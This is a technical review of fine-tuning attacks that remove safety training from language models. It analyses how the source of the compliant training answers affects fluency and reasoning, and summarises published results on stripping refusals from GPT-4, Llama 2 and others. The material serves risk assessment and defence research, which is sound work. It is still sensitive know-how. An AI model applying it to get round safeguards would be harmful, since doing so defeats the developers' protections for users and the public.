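# Where the answers in safety-removal training data come from, and how their source affects a model's fluency and reasoning

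## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and where the training answers come from

Safety-removal fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Someone collects such requests and trains the model to comply with them, usually by pairing each request with a compliant answer, or completion. People, another language model, or the model being trained (the target model) can write the completions. Their source may matter because models that have lost their refusals sometimes also write less fluently and reason less well. One explanation is that this damage comes from training on answers the target model didn't write, rather than from removing the refusals.

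### What safety training adds, and why it comes off easily

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text (pretraining), which supplies its knowledge, including knowledge that people could use to do harm. Later rounds of training turn it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it writes its own answers, and scores based on people's preferences determine which kinds of answer become more likely. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to decline requests that the developer's usage policy forbids. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used Meta's and OpenAI's policies to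 build a test of 330 such requests in 11 categories, including malware and fraud.

Refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time on that test. When they made the version of the model without safety training begin its answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and the model had presumably learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by raising the probability of a few opening tokens and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. The researchers argue that current models take this shortcut, and they call the result shallow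 safety alignment.

Further training can remove what safety training added at a few positions. In the same experiments, six updates to the model's weights on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless examples can also raise this rate. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

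Guo and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned model's internal states. On harmful requests, a signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but a signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's state over from the safe model restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token anyway. It is more telling that ten safety examples brought the harmful rate back to zero. The fine-tuning seems to have overridden the refusals in these models rather than erased them.

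*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises one explanation for why later training pulls in this direction, called "elasticity". On this account, a disturbed model moves back towards the data that dominated its training, and pretraining text outweighs safety data by orders of magnitude. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a comparable "rebound" term, which grows as the model becomes more strongly aligned and as its range of answers narrows. The theory also predicts that a model relearns its refusals faster than it first learned them, which fits the ten-example recovery.

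None of this is settled. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews several such explanations and still lists deep alignment as an open challenge. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not establish that post-training changes only style or leaves the core of reasoning untouched. If refusal is a thin, separate layer, removing it should not reduce fluency or reasoning, and any loss must come from something else in the training, with the text of the answers the most obvious candidate. If refusal and reasoning share mechanisms, removing refusal might cause some loss no matter who writes the answers.

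### Learning from given answers and learning from one's own

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of completions. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, it looks for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a request, sᵢ the standing instructions that come with it, aᵢ the given answer and θ the model's starting weights. The smaller the sum, the more probable the given answers have become. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. In practice, then, training is a long run of small corrections. At each position the procedure takes the given answer up to that point and raises the probability of whichever token comes next in it.

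Huang and colleagues write the training signal at each position as the model's predicted distribution minus the target, so a larger gap between the two produces a stronger push. If the model gave the next token a probability of 0.9, the gap on that token is 0.1, compared with 0.99 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, or for whether an improbable token is the point of the example or just a habit of whoever wrote it.

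Reinforcement learning doesn't require training data that includes answers. The model writes several answers to each request, a scoring program rates them, and the update makes the better-rated ones more likely. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical advantage for an attacker, who needs only the requests. Data generated by the current version of the model during training is called on-policy. Because the method learns from these samples, it can only strengthen answers that appear among them at least occasionally. The defence in *TokenBuncher* uses this limit by narrowing the range of answers a model gives to harmful requests.

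Supervised fine-tuning can use the target model's own answers instead of borrowed ones if someone samples answers from the model, saves them as a fixed dataset and trains the model on it. Switching to reinforcement learning changes more than the source of the answers. The model also learns from its badly rated samples, and the procedure commonly includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A comparison of supervised fine-tuning on borrowed answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own samples therefore cannot, by itself, show that a difference in results comes from the source of the answers.

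Either kind of training changes weights that the model uses for everything, so an update aimed at one sort of request also affects its answers to others. Losing existing abilities through further training is called catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that it could be one reason harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, and the term also covers losses in other abilities, such as arithmetic. However, a lower score does not prove that an ability is gone. Guo and colleagues' models seemed to have lost their refusals, but ten examples restored them. Adding safety training can also weaken reasoning, which is known as the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this loss to a mismatch between the safety data and the target model.

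### Three sources of completions

A well-aligned model refuses to write the answers that safety removal calls for, so early researchers got them elsewhere. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) took theirs from text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model that answered sensitive questions readily. They gave two reasons for not writing the answers by hand. The first was that human annotation is expensive. The second was that text from a language model has low entropy, meaning roughly that each next word is easy to predict, so a model should be able to learn from it without damage to its abilities. This second reason is an early form of the provenance hypothesis, though Yang and colleagues use it to justify a design choice. It also assumes that text predictable to the model that wrote it is predictable to the different model that learns from it, which need not be true.

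Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) faced the same obstacle with a stronger target in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. They collected requests that GPT-4 refused and had a weaker model, a version of Llama 2 70B without safeguards, answer them. Discarding the answers that were not harmful left 340 pairs of requests and answers. They list as a limitation that they tried no other model as the source of answers.

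Later studies often use an existing dataset instead. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one intended to make models safer. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, answered provocative questions, and more than 70 crowdworkers labelled the results. In the smaller of the two releases, 57% of the question-and-answer pairs are labelled "unsafe", so the dataset can also be used to remove safety training. Feng and colleagues used it this way to test their defence, training on Alpaca's answers in their supervised runs and using only the questions in their reinforcement-learning runs.

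Completions written by people are rarer than descriptions of the datasets suggest. Qi and colleagues drew their harmful examples from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) introduced the dataset, in which people tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful replies. People wrote only the prompts. According to *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), the replies came from four types of model, ranging from a plain language model to one with RLHF. Qi and colleagues also drafted ten examples by hand for a separate experiment, but those contain no harmful text.

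The remaining source is the target model itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, so the model learned from text it had generated. Such answers fit the target because it wrote them, but they cannot easily contain anything it does not know, whereas answers from another source can, at least in principle.

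### Quality and familiarity

An answer from another model differs from the target model's own answer in both quality and familiarity, which discussions often conflate. Quality is whether the answer is correct, clear and to the point. Familiarity is how likely the target model would have been to write it, and an unlikely answer is called off-distribution. Unlike quality, familiarity depends on the model, so the same text can be off-distribution for one model but not for another. Quality is also separate from harmlessness. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank answers separately for each, because a full and accurate answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful.

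Suppose the question is how many minutes there are in three and a half hours, and the target model usually sets out such sums in a full sentence. All four combinations are possible:

| | Familiar to the target model | Unfamiliar to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answer** | An hour has 60 minutes, so 3.5 hours is 3.5 × 60 = 210 minutes. | Seven half-hours, thirty apiece: two hundred and ten. |
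| **Poor answer** | An hour has 60 minutes, so 3.5 hours is 3.5 × 60 = 180 minutes. | 200ish, bit more if you count the tea break |

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For an answer y of T tokens to a request q, it is

PPL(y | q) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

To compute perplexity, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, averages these over the answer, flips the sign and takes the exponential. If an answer has four tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.5, each term is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693, and so is the average, which makes the perplexity exp(0.693) ≈ 2. If the model gave each token a probability of 0.1, the average is about 2.303 and the perplexity is 10. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing among at each step, and a lower value means the answer is more familiar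 to the model.

Perplexity is a poor guide to correctness because it is an average. Suppose the wrong sum in the table has twenty tokens, nineteen with a probability of 0.9 and one, the false total, with a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is about 1.56, lower than in the first worked example. Perplexity also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. To measure how foreign a set of completions is to a target model, one needs that model's probabilities from before training, not those of the model that wrote the completions.

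Work on harmless data has already separated the strength of the model that writes the answers from how well those answers fit the target model. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) gathered answers from several models and kept, for each question, the one to which the target model assigned the highest probability. This beat training on answers from the strongest model in the pool. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared 20 answer-writing models from seven families and found that stronger models were not necessarily better teachers. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend relying only on a model's own output, though, warning that strict sampling from the base model risks instability, stagnating knowledge and the reinforcement of its biases.

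In safety-removal data, lower-quality answers also tend to be less familiar to the target model. A weaker model's answers, for example, are likely to be both worse than the target's own and less like what the target would write. If the target is less capable after training, the cause may be the poor quality of the answers, or it may be that training on unfamiliar text does harm whatever its quality. Comparing the model before and after training is not enough to distinguish the two.

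### Why it matters what a stripped model can still do

Reports on earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe only the released version, and anyone with the weights can make another version. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that a risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

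Such a test shows the most a model can do only if removing the refusals leaves its other abilities intact. If an evaluator trains the model on answers that fit it poorly and this makes it less capable, the score will be low, and the evaluator may mistake a flaw in the training data for a limit of the model. Someone with better data could then get more out of the same weights than the assessment indicated.

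The same question matters to defenders. Feng and colleagues point out that a model without refusals but with damaged reasoning poses much less of a threat in complex tasks, and they designed their defence so that attempts to remove the safeguards also reduce the model's capability. If removing refusals always did some of this damage, defenders would have some protection without doing anything. But if the damage comes from training on answers the model didn't write, an attacker can avoid it by training on the model's own samples.

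## Why unfamiliar answers change more than a model's refusals

The argument against training on answers from other sources starts from two mathematical results. The first shows that training pushes hardest towards the individual tokens that the target model was least likely to write. The second applies to whole answers, and splits the change that training has to make into a part that every compliant answer requires and a part that depends on the answer's source.

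### The pull of one token

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token k with score zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss L = −log pₐ, where a is the token that comes next in the given answer. Putting the softmax formula into this loss gives

L = −zₐ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

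The derivative of −zₐ with respect to zₐ is −1. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any score zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ again. So

∂L/∂zₐ = pₐ − 1, and ∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ for every other token k

Training moves each token's score in the direction that lowers the loss. The given token's score rises in proportion to 1 − pₐ, which is 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 and 0.95 when it is 0.05. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of them fall most. *SIEVE* (2026), a method for making vision-language models forget chosen examples, reverses the sign of this derivative to push a model away from those examples.

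By the same formula, a model's own unselected answers cause no change on average at the start of training. Suppose the model begins a certain answer with "An" 90% of the time and with "Seven" 10% of the time. In a large set of its own answers, nine in ten begin with "An" and raise that token's score by 0.1, while one in ten begins with "Seven" and lowers the score of "An" by 0.9. The average change in the score of "An" is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If another author begins with "Seven" nine times in ten, the average change is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.8. Training on that author's answers therefore moves the model towards the author's habits, including those unrelated to refusing. Selecting among the model's own answers, for instance by keeping only the compliant ones, also produces a net change, but that change comes from the selection alone.

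In real data, the average gap can be small. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average probability of 71% for the tokens in a training dataset and 76% for tokens the model sampled itself. The average pull is therefore 0.29 for the dataset and 0.24 for the model's own tokens, a difference of about a fifth. But the two kinds of text can differ much more in their share of very unlikely tokens. *MixSD* (2026), a study of how to teach models new facts, counted the tokens to which the model gave a probability below roughly one in 3,000 before training. They made up 27% to 42% of the standard training answers on its factual datasets, but only 4% to 8% once the model had put the same facts largely in its own words. This is an extreme case because the facts were invented for the experiment.

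A model may give a token a low probability because it spread its probability over many tokens, or because it put nearly all of it on a different one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a "confident conflict". Their example is a picture of a ball that the training answer labels a "truncated icosahedron". They separate the two cases by entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is low when one token has most of the probability. When they trained without the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, the model's general abilities hardly declined.

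The formula for the scores explains little of this effect. When pₐ is 0.05, the upward push is 0.95 in either case. Only the downward pushes differ, because they fall on one strong rival in a conflict and are spread over many tokens otherwise. This can lengthen the whole push by a factor of at most √2. Diao and colleagues argue that displacing a strong favourite takes larger changes to the weights, which can overwrite what the model uses elsewhere. But leaving tokens out also means less training, and they concede that the model then learned the new task poorly. A gentler version, which only makes low-entropy tokens count less in training, reduced the drop in general scores from 4.6 points to 1.0 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only from 6.0 to 3.9 on GLM4-9B.

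Training a model to stop refusing also creates confident conflicts. A model whose refusals nearly all open with the same phrases gives any other opening a very low probability, so every compliant answer conflicts with its predictions at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues removed the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss and the gradient were far larger on those tokens than on later ones, and the model's probabilities also changed most there. Any compliant answer produces these large gradients, whoever wrote it. The same gradients remove the refusals, so a method that skipped every confident conflict would leave the refusals in place. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes the same trade-off in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model has to learn improbable tokens but learning them can damage its existing abilities.

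### How a pull reaches other abilities

Each pull changes weights that the model also uses for other requests. Take a training answer u and an unrelated answer v, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem. For each of them, a gradient lists how strongly its log-probability responds to each weight. A small training step of size η on u changes the log-probability of v by approximately

Δ log p(v) ≈ η · ∇log p(v) · ∇log p(u)

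The product of the gradients is the sum, over all weights, of u's entry times v's entry. If a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for u and (1, −3) for v, the product is (2 × 1) + (1 × −3) = −1, so making u more probable makes v less probable. If no weight has a nonzero entry in both gradients, the product is zero and v's probability doesn't change.

Training on a single token has almost no effect on the model, but an answer may have 400 tokens, and a dataset may hold thousands of answers. Over that many tokens, random differences between the author's wording and the model's tend to cancel out, while consistent differences add up. For example, the author's sentences may always be shorter, the steps may always come in a different order, or the result may always be given without a check. The model uses the same weights to write out the steps of a harmful answer and an arithmetic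 answer, so a habit it picks up in one can appear in the other.

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) write the formula above with three factors: the push on the training answer's scores, the sensitivity of the old answer to its own scores, and a carry-over term for how much a change in one set of scores changes the other. They expect the carry-over term to matter most, because the other two factors have upper limits. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that this term stays fairly stable during training while the push gradually changes.

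The product of two gradients is the same in either order, so training on u affects v as much as training on v would affect u. Zhang and colleagues use this symmetry to explain why familiar answers do less harm. If learning arithmetic in pretraining also made answer u more probable, then training on u should support arithmetic. This is plausible but isn't a proof, because u may be probable for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, and the symmetry holds only for small steps from the same weights. Their measurements also complicate the explanation. On the smaller of two vision-language models, reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o generally had a lower estimated carry-over than the model's own, yet it caused more forgetting. They attribute this to the direction of the change, arguing that GPT-4o's less familiar text moved the model in a way less compatible with its existing knowledge.

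*MixSD* tested the importance of direction separately. For each weight, it estimated how strongly a small change would alter the model's probabilities on general test material, a quantity called Fisher information. It then calculated a ratio that is higher when training has moved the sensitive weights more than the others. If a model has two weights with sensitivities of 9 and 1, the average is 5, so an update to the first weight alone scores 9/5 = 1.8 and an equally large update to the second alone scores 1/5 = 0.2. Across about 40 saved versions of each of three Qwen3 models, this ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, while the total distance the weights had moved correlated with forgetting at only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. These correlations can't establish the cause, but they count against the view that a model forgets in proportion to how much it changes.

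The same study also examined the smallest model's errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after the model had learned a large set of invented facts from standard answers. Of these errors, 50.7% contained fictional names from the training data, 48.0% were short stock answers without any reasoning, and only 0.4% were coherent attempts at an answer.

### What a set of answers costs

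Single tokens give no total for a whole dataset. KL divergence does. Let r(y) be the probability that a source writes answer y to some request, and p(y) the probability that the target model writes it. Then

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log( r(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence, KL(r ‖ p), compares the source's distribution over answers, r, with the model's, p. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the source is than the model to write each answer, then averages this over the answers the source would give. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping r and p generally changes it. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retaining by Doing* that the average loss in supervised fine-tuning equals KL(r ‖ p) plus the entropy of the source, which training can't alter. The KL divergence before training is therefore the part of the loss that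 training can remove only by changing the model.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, use it to compare sources of answers for adding safety training to reasoning models. They assume a filter, meaning any fixed rule that accepts or rejects each answer. Let a be the total probability that the model already gives to acceptable answers. Let p⁺ be the model restricted to those answers, so that p⁺(y) = p(y)/a if the filter accepts y and zero if not. For any source r that gives only acceptable answers, their lemma states that

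KL(r ‖ p) = −log a + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The proof takes a few lines. For every acceptable answer, p(y) = a · p⁺(y). Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log( r(y) / (a · p⁺(y)) ) = −log a · Σ r(y) + Σ r(y) log( r(y) / p⁺(y) )

The probabilities r(y) add up to 1, so the first sum reduces to −log a, and the second sum is KL(r ‖ p⁺) by definition. The term −log a is the same for every source. KL(r ‖ p⁺) is zero only if the source gives the acceptable answers in exactly the proportions the model would, so any other source requires a larger change.

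Suppose the filter accepts two answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. Then a is 0.08 and the unavoidable cost is −log 0.08 ≈ 2.53. Restricted to these answers, the model would write A 75% of the time and B 25%. An outside source that splits them 0.1 to 0.9 adds

0.1 × log(0.1/0.75) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.25) ≈ −0.20 + 1.15 = 0.95

The total is 3.48. With other splits, and each figure rounded separately, the costs are:

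| Source of the answers | Share of A | Share of B | Unavoidable | Added by source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own acceptable answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.53 | 0 | 2.53 |
| A source that gives both equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.53 | 0.14 | 2.67 |
| A source that always gives A | 1 | 0 | 2.53 | 0.29 | 2.81 |
| The outside source | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.53 | 0.95 | 3.48 |

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how well a source fits the model. Answers from the source that always gives A have an average −log p of 2.81, compared with 3.09 for the model's own mixture, so they look more familiar. Training on them still changes the model more, because it has to stop writing B. Keeping only the most probable answer to each question therefore doesn't give the smallest KL divergence.

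Lee and colleagues' filter accepts safe answers, but the same proof describes safety removal if the filter accepts compliant answers instead. Then a is the probability that the model already complies, −log a measures the change needed to drop the refusal, and KL(r ‖ p⁺) measures the change needed to adopt someone else's way of complying. If removing refusals causes damage no matter who writes the answers, that damage belongs to the first term, −log a, while the provenance hypothesis is about the second.

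With two short answers, the unavoidable change, dropping the refusal, is the larger one. But real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and KL(r ‖ p⁺) is a sum over all of them. An author who differs from the model by an average of 0.05 per token adds 20 over 400 tokens. The change from dropping the refusal hardly grows with length, because refusals and compliant answers differ from the opening tokens. For long answers, the source could therefore account for most of the change.

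### Where the lemma stops

In a model with strong safety training, a is small. The minimum change is 4.20 when a is 0.015, and 13.8 when a is one in a million. Even the best-fitting answers then require a considerable change, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that this change leaves the model's reasoning intact. Acceptable samples are also rare when a is small.

Lee and colleagues address the second problem in their own setting, where sampling directly from a reasoning model can yield few acceptable refusals of harmful requests. They put an instruction to refuse in front of such requests, which makes refusals more common but can also alter their proportions. Their theorem compares the result with answers from an outside teacher model. If λ is the share of harmful requests in the data, the teacher's average KL divergence exceeds that of the self-generated answers by

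(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h − λH

Here G_b and G_h are the loss the teacher adds on harmless and harmful requests, and H is the loss the steering adds. The unavoidable loss is the same for teacher-written and self-generated answers, so it cancels out. Self-generated answers add no loss on harmless requests because the model answers those without steering.

Suppose steering raises the probability of A from 0.06 to 0.30, a factor of five, and that of B from 0.02 to 0.30, a factor of fifteen. The filter now accepts 60% of the samples instead of 8%, but the split between A and B has moved from 75–25 to 50–50, so H is 0.14. If steering had multiplied both probabilities by the same number, H would be zero. Lee and colleagues prove that H is at most the average of log(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly steering multiplies the acceptable answers. Here V is 1/3, so the limit is 0.29. The teacher that splits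 the answers 0.1 to 0.9 still does worse than the steered model on this request, but one that split them 0.7 to 0.3 would do better, adding less than 0.01 compared with the steered model's 0.14. The advantage of self-generated answers therefore depends on how close their distribution is to the original model's, not on which model wrote them.

For example, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training on solutions it had written unaided lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 54.79 to 51.04. Training on solutions it had written while being shown a correct one lowered the score to 20.21. These guided solutions were about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 12,000 for the unaided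 ones, and contained few of the words, such as "wait" and "perhaps", that the model usually uses to express doubt before it tries another approach.

Lee and colleagues say that the KL divergence of the training answers doesn't determine how well the model performs afterwards. The divergence adds up differences in probability on the training requests, whereas the drop in performance is on other requests, such as arithmetic problems, and depends on which weights change. Lee and colleagues do prove that restricting the model to acceptable answers changes its average score on the same requests by at most 1 − a, where a is the share of its answers that the filter accepts. This limit is one percentage point if the filter accepts 99% of the answers to harmless requests, but 92 points if a is 0.08, which allows almost any change in the score.

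The comparison also describes only the start of training, because a fixed set of answers matches the model that wrote them less closely as its weights change. Chen and colleagues found that answers from the initial model alone were not enough to prevent forgetting.

### Rival explanations for the loss

Borrowed answers often differ from the model's own in ways other than being unfamiliar, and each of these differences could reduce fluency or reasoning on its own. The most obvious difference is errors, since a model trained on a weaker model's mistakes may learn to make them. But errors don't seem to be the whole explanation. In their main experiments, Diao and colleagues kept only problems that a much larger Qwen3 model had answered correctly, and the 4-billion-parameter model's general scores still fell from 81.1 to 76.5. Errors may still have a large effect where the answers contain many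 of them, as a weak model's answers to difficult requests probably do.

Length and format are harder to separate from familiarity. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with only the final answers and once with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, fell from 84.1 to 15.1 with the final answers but only to 79.9 with GPT-4o's reasoning. Neither set came from the model, so an outside source can't explain the gap. A model's own text can do similar harm in the wrong format. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from a Qwen3 model's own refusals before training it on them, its average reasoning score was 57.8 instead of 77.2.

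Some of these losses may reflect a change in answer format rather than lost ability. After training on bare answers to jigsaw puzzles, Zhang and colleagues' vision-language model often replied with a list of numbers when a test required labelled boxes around objects, and its score on one such test dropped from 88.8 to 6.1. It may still have been able to find the objects. But a model that normally reasons first is unlikely to give a bare answer, so the new format is also unfamiliar to it. To separate the effect of format from that of unfamiliar wording, an experimenter would have to keep length and layout the same and vary only the wording.

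Finally, the loss may come from the size of the training steps. In the formula for the effect on an unrelated answer, everything scales with the step size η, so the same answers do more damage when the steps are larger. Chen and colleagues observed this when training a model on its own answers. Large steps brought the model to a high score on the new task, but often with severe forgetting. With smaller steps, it forgot less but never reached that score, even after more passes through the data.

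This complicates comparisons between sources, because different answers need different amounts of training. In the jigsaw experiment, the smaller model reached 53% after 200 steps on bare answers, but took 4,100 steps to reach 70% on GPT-4o's reasoning. Comparing sources after the same number of steps can therefore rank them differently from comparing them at the same level of success. For safety removal, it is fairer to compare models that have lost their refusals to the same degree, since a source can also appear harmless because it has barely changed the model.

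## Before-and-after studies of models stripped with borrowed answers

The researchers who first removed refusals by fine-tuning wanted to know whether the method worked and whether the model was still useful afterwards. They trained on answers from one source and tested the model before and after, without comparing sources. In 2023 most of them found almost no loss of ability, even though the answers usually came from other models, which is some evidence against the provenance hypothesis. But Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found much larger losses in most of six newer models after training them mainly on text from books.

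### Small losses in 2023

Zhan and colleagues trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on their 340 answers from Llama 2 70B. On 59 requests kept out of the training data, the share that GPT-4 answered harmfully rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. They gave GPT-3.5 the same training and ran both models on standard tests:

| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
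| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| AGIEval (exams written for people) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 | 0.397 |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| WinoGrande (what a word in a sentence refers to) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 | 0.552 |

Zhan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 stayed useful even though a weaker model had written the training examples. A fifth score, for how informative the model's answers were, rose from 0.985 to 0.996, but a model can raise that score just by refusing fewer questions.

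GPT-4 lost a little on all four tests, while GPT-3.5 gained on three. This is roughly what we would expect if answers do more damage the less they resemble what the target would write, since GPT-4 was much the stronger model and probably had less in common with Llama 2. But GPT-3.5's scores could not have dropped much on two of the tests. It started near 0.5 on WinoGrande, which is what guessing between the two options would score, and at 2% on GSM8K. That 2% is suspiciously low, because the much smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 26.1% of such problems in tests by Yang and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues probably didn't let the models work through the steps, in which case the test measured very little of the models' reasoning.

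Yang and colleagues tested more models, training eight from five organisations on 100 answers each from text-davinci-001. They checked these answers by hand and corrected some of the grammar, so a little of the wording was human. Before training, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions. Afterwards, every model did so for at least 98% of them. The largest fall in a model's average score across six tests of knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and comprehension was one point, for Vicuna-7B, and the largest rise was 2.6 points, for InternLM-7B.

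Individual scores changed more than these averages. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Falcon-7B fell from 27.2 to 20.8, but Baichuan 2 13B rose from 41.3 to 49.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have been restricting some abilities, which the attack released. The changes could also be noise, or reflect a difference in how the models set out their answers, since training on the same 100 examples raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

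*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) found no apparent loss of ability in the largest Llama 2 model. After training, the model refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests on the main test. Its MMLU score went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, went from 0.82 to 0.83. Mixtral, a newer model, fell slightly on both, from 0.683 to 0.676 on MMLU and from 0.859 to 0.853 on HellaSwag. Lermen and colleagues call their training data "synthetic", which suggests that a language model wrote the answers, but they don't name the model. They also withheld the dataset to make the attack harder to copy, so their result isn't evidence for or against any particular source.

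These tests could easily have missed a loss of fluency. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice. Yang and colleagues scored MMLU and two of their other tests by checking which listed answer the model gave the highest probability, so the model never had to write anything. A model could write worse prose, or lose track of a long argument, and still rank the right option first.

Arithmetic is different because the model has to write out its working. In Yang and colleagues' results, the arithmetic score fell in seven of the eight models, by up to three points. The exception was Falcon-7B, which solved fewer than 5% of the problems both before and after. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, seven or more of the eight would fall about 4% of the time. With six tests, one such pattern isn't very surprising. Still, these small drops are the clearest sign of lost reasoning in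 the 2023 results.

### Losses in conversation and under false information

Qi and colleagues did test written answers. They used MT-Bench, in which a model replies to open questions over two turns and a stronger model rates the replies from 1 to 10. They tested the original GPT-3.5 and three versions of it that they had fine-tuned on different data:

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Harmful answers after training | MT-Bench |
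|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 8.00 |
| Harmful requests and answers | Anthropic's models | 100 | 91.8% | 7.46 |
| Harmless examples of obedience | The researchers | 10 | 87.3% | 6.62 |
| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | text-davinci-003 | About 50,000 | 31.8% | 6.68 |

Training on the borrowed harmful answers lowered the score the least. These answers came from the experiments in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which used models with 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The ten human-written examples lowered the score more than twice as much, although there were far fewer of them. Training on Alpaca left most refusals in place but still lowered the score by 1.32 points. The size of the drop in these three runs therefore didn't match how thoroughly the training had removed refusals.

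The datasets in the table differ in more than their source, so the results don't rank the sources. The model went through the ten handwritten examples twice as many times as the 100 harmful ones, and those ten were in a very unusual style. Alpaca had hundreds of times more examples than either. Qi and colleagues offer a different explanation for Alpaca's effect, based on quality. They argue that GPT-3.5 owed its ability to high-quality instruction tuning and RLHF, which more training on another instruction dataset could only dilute. An explanation based on familiarity would predict the same fall.

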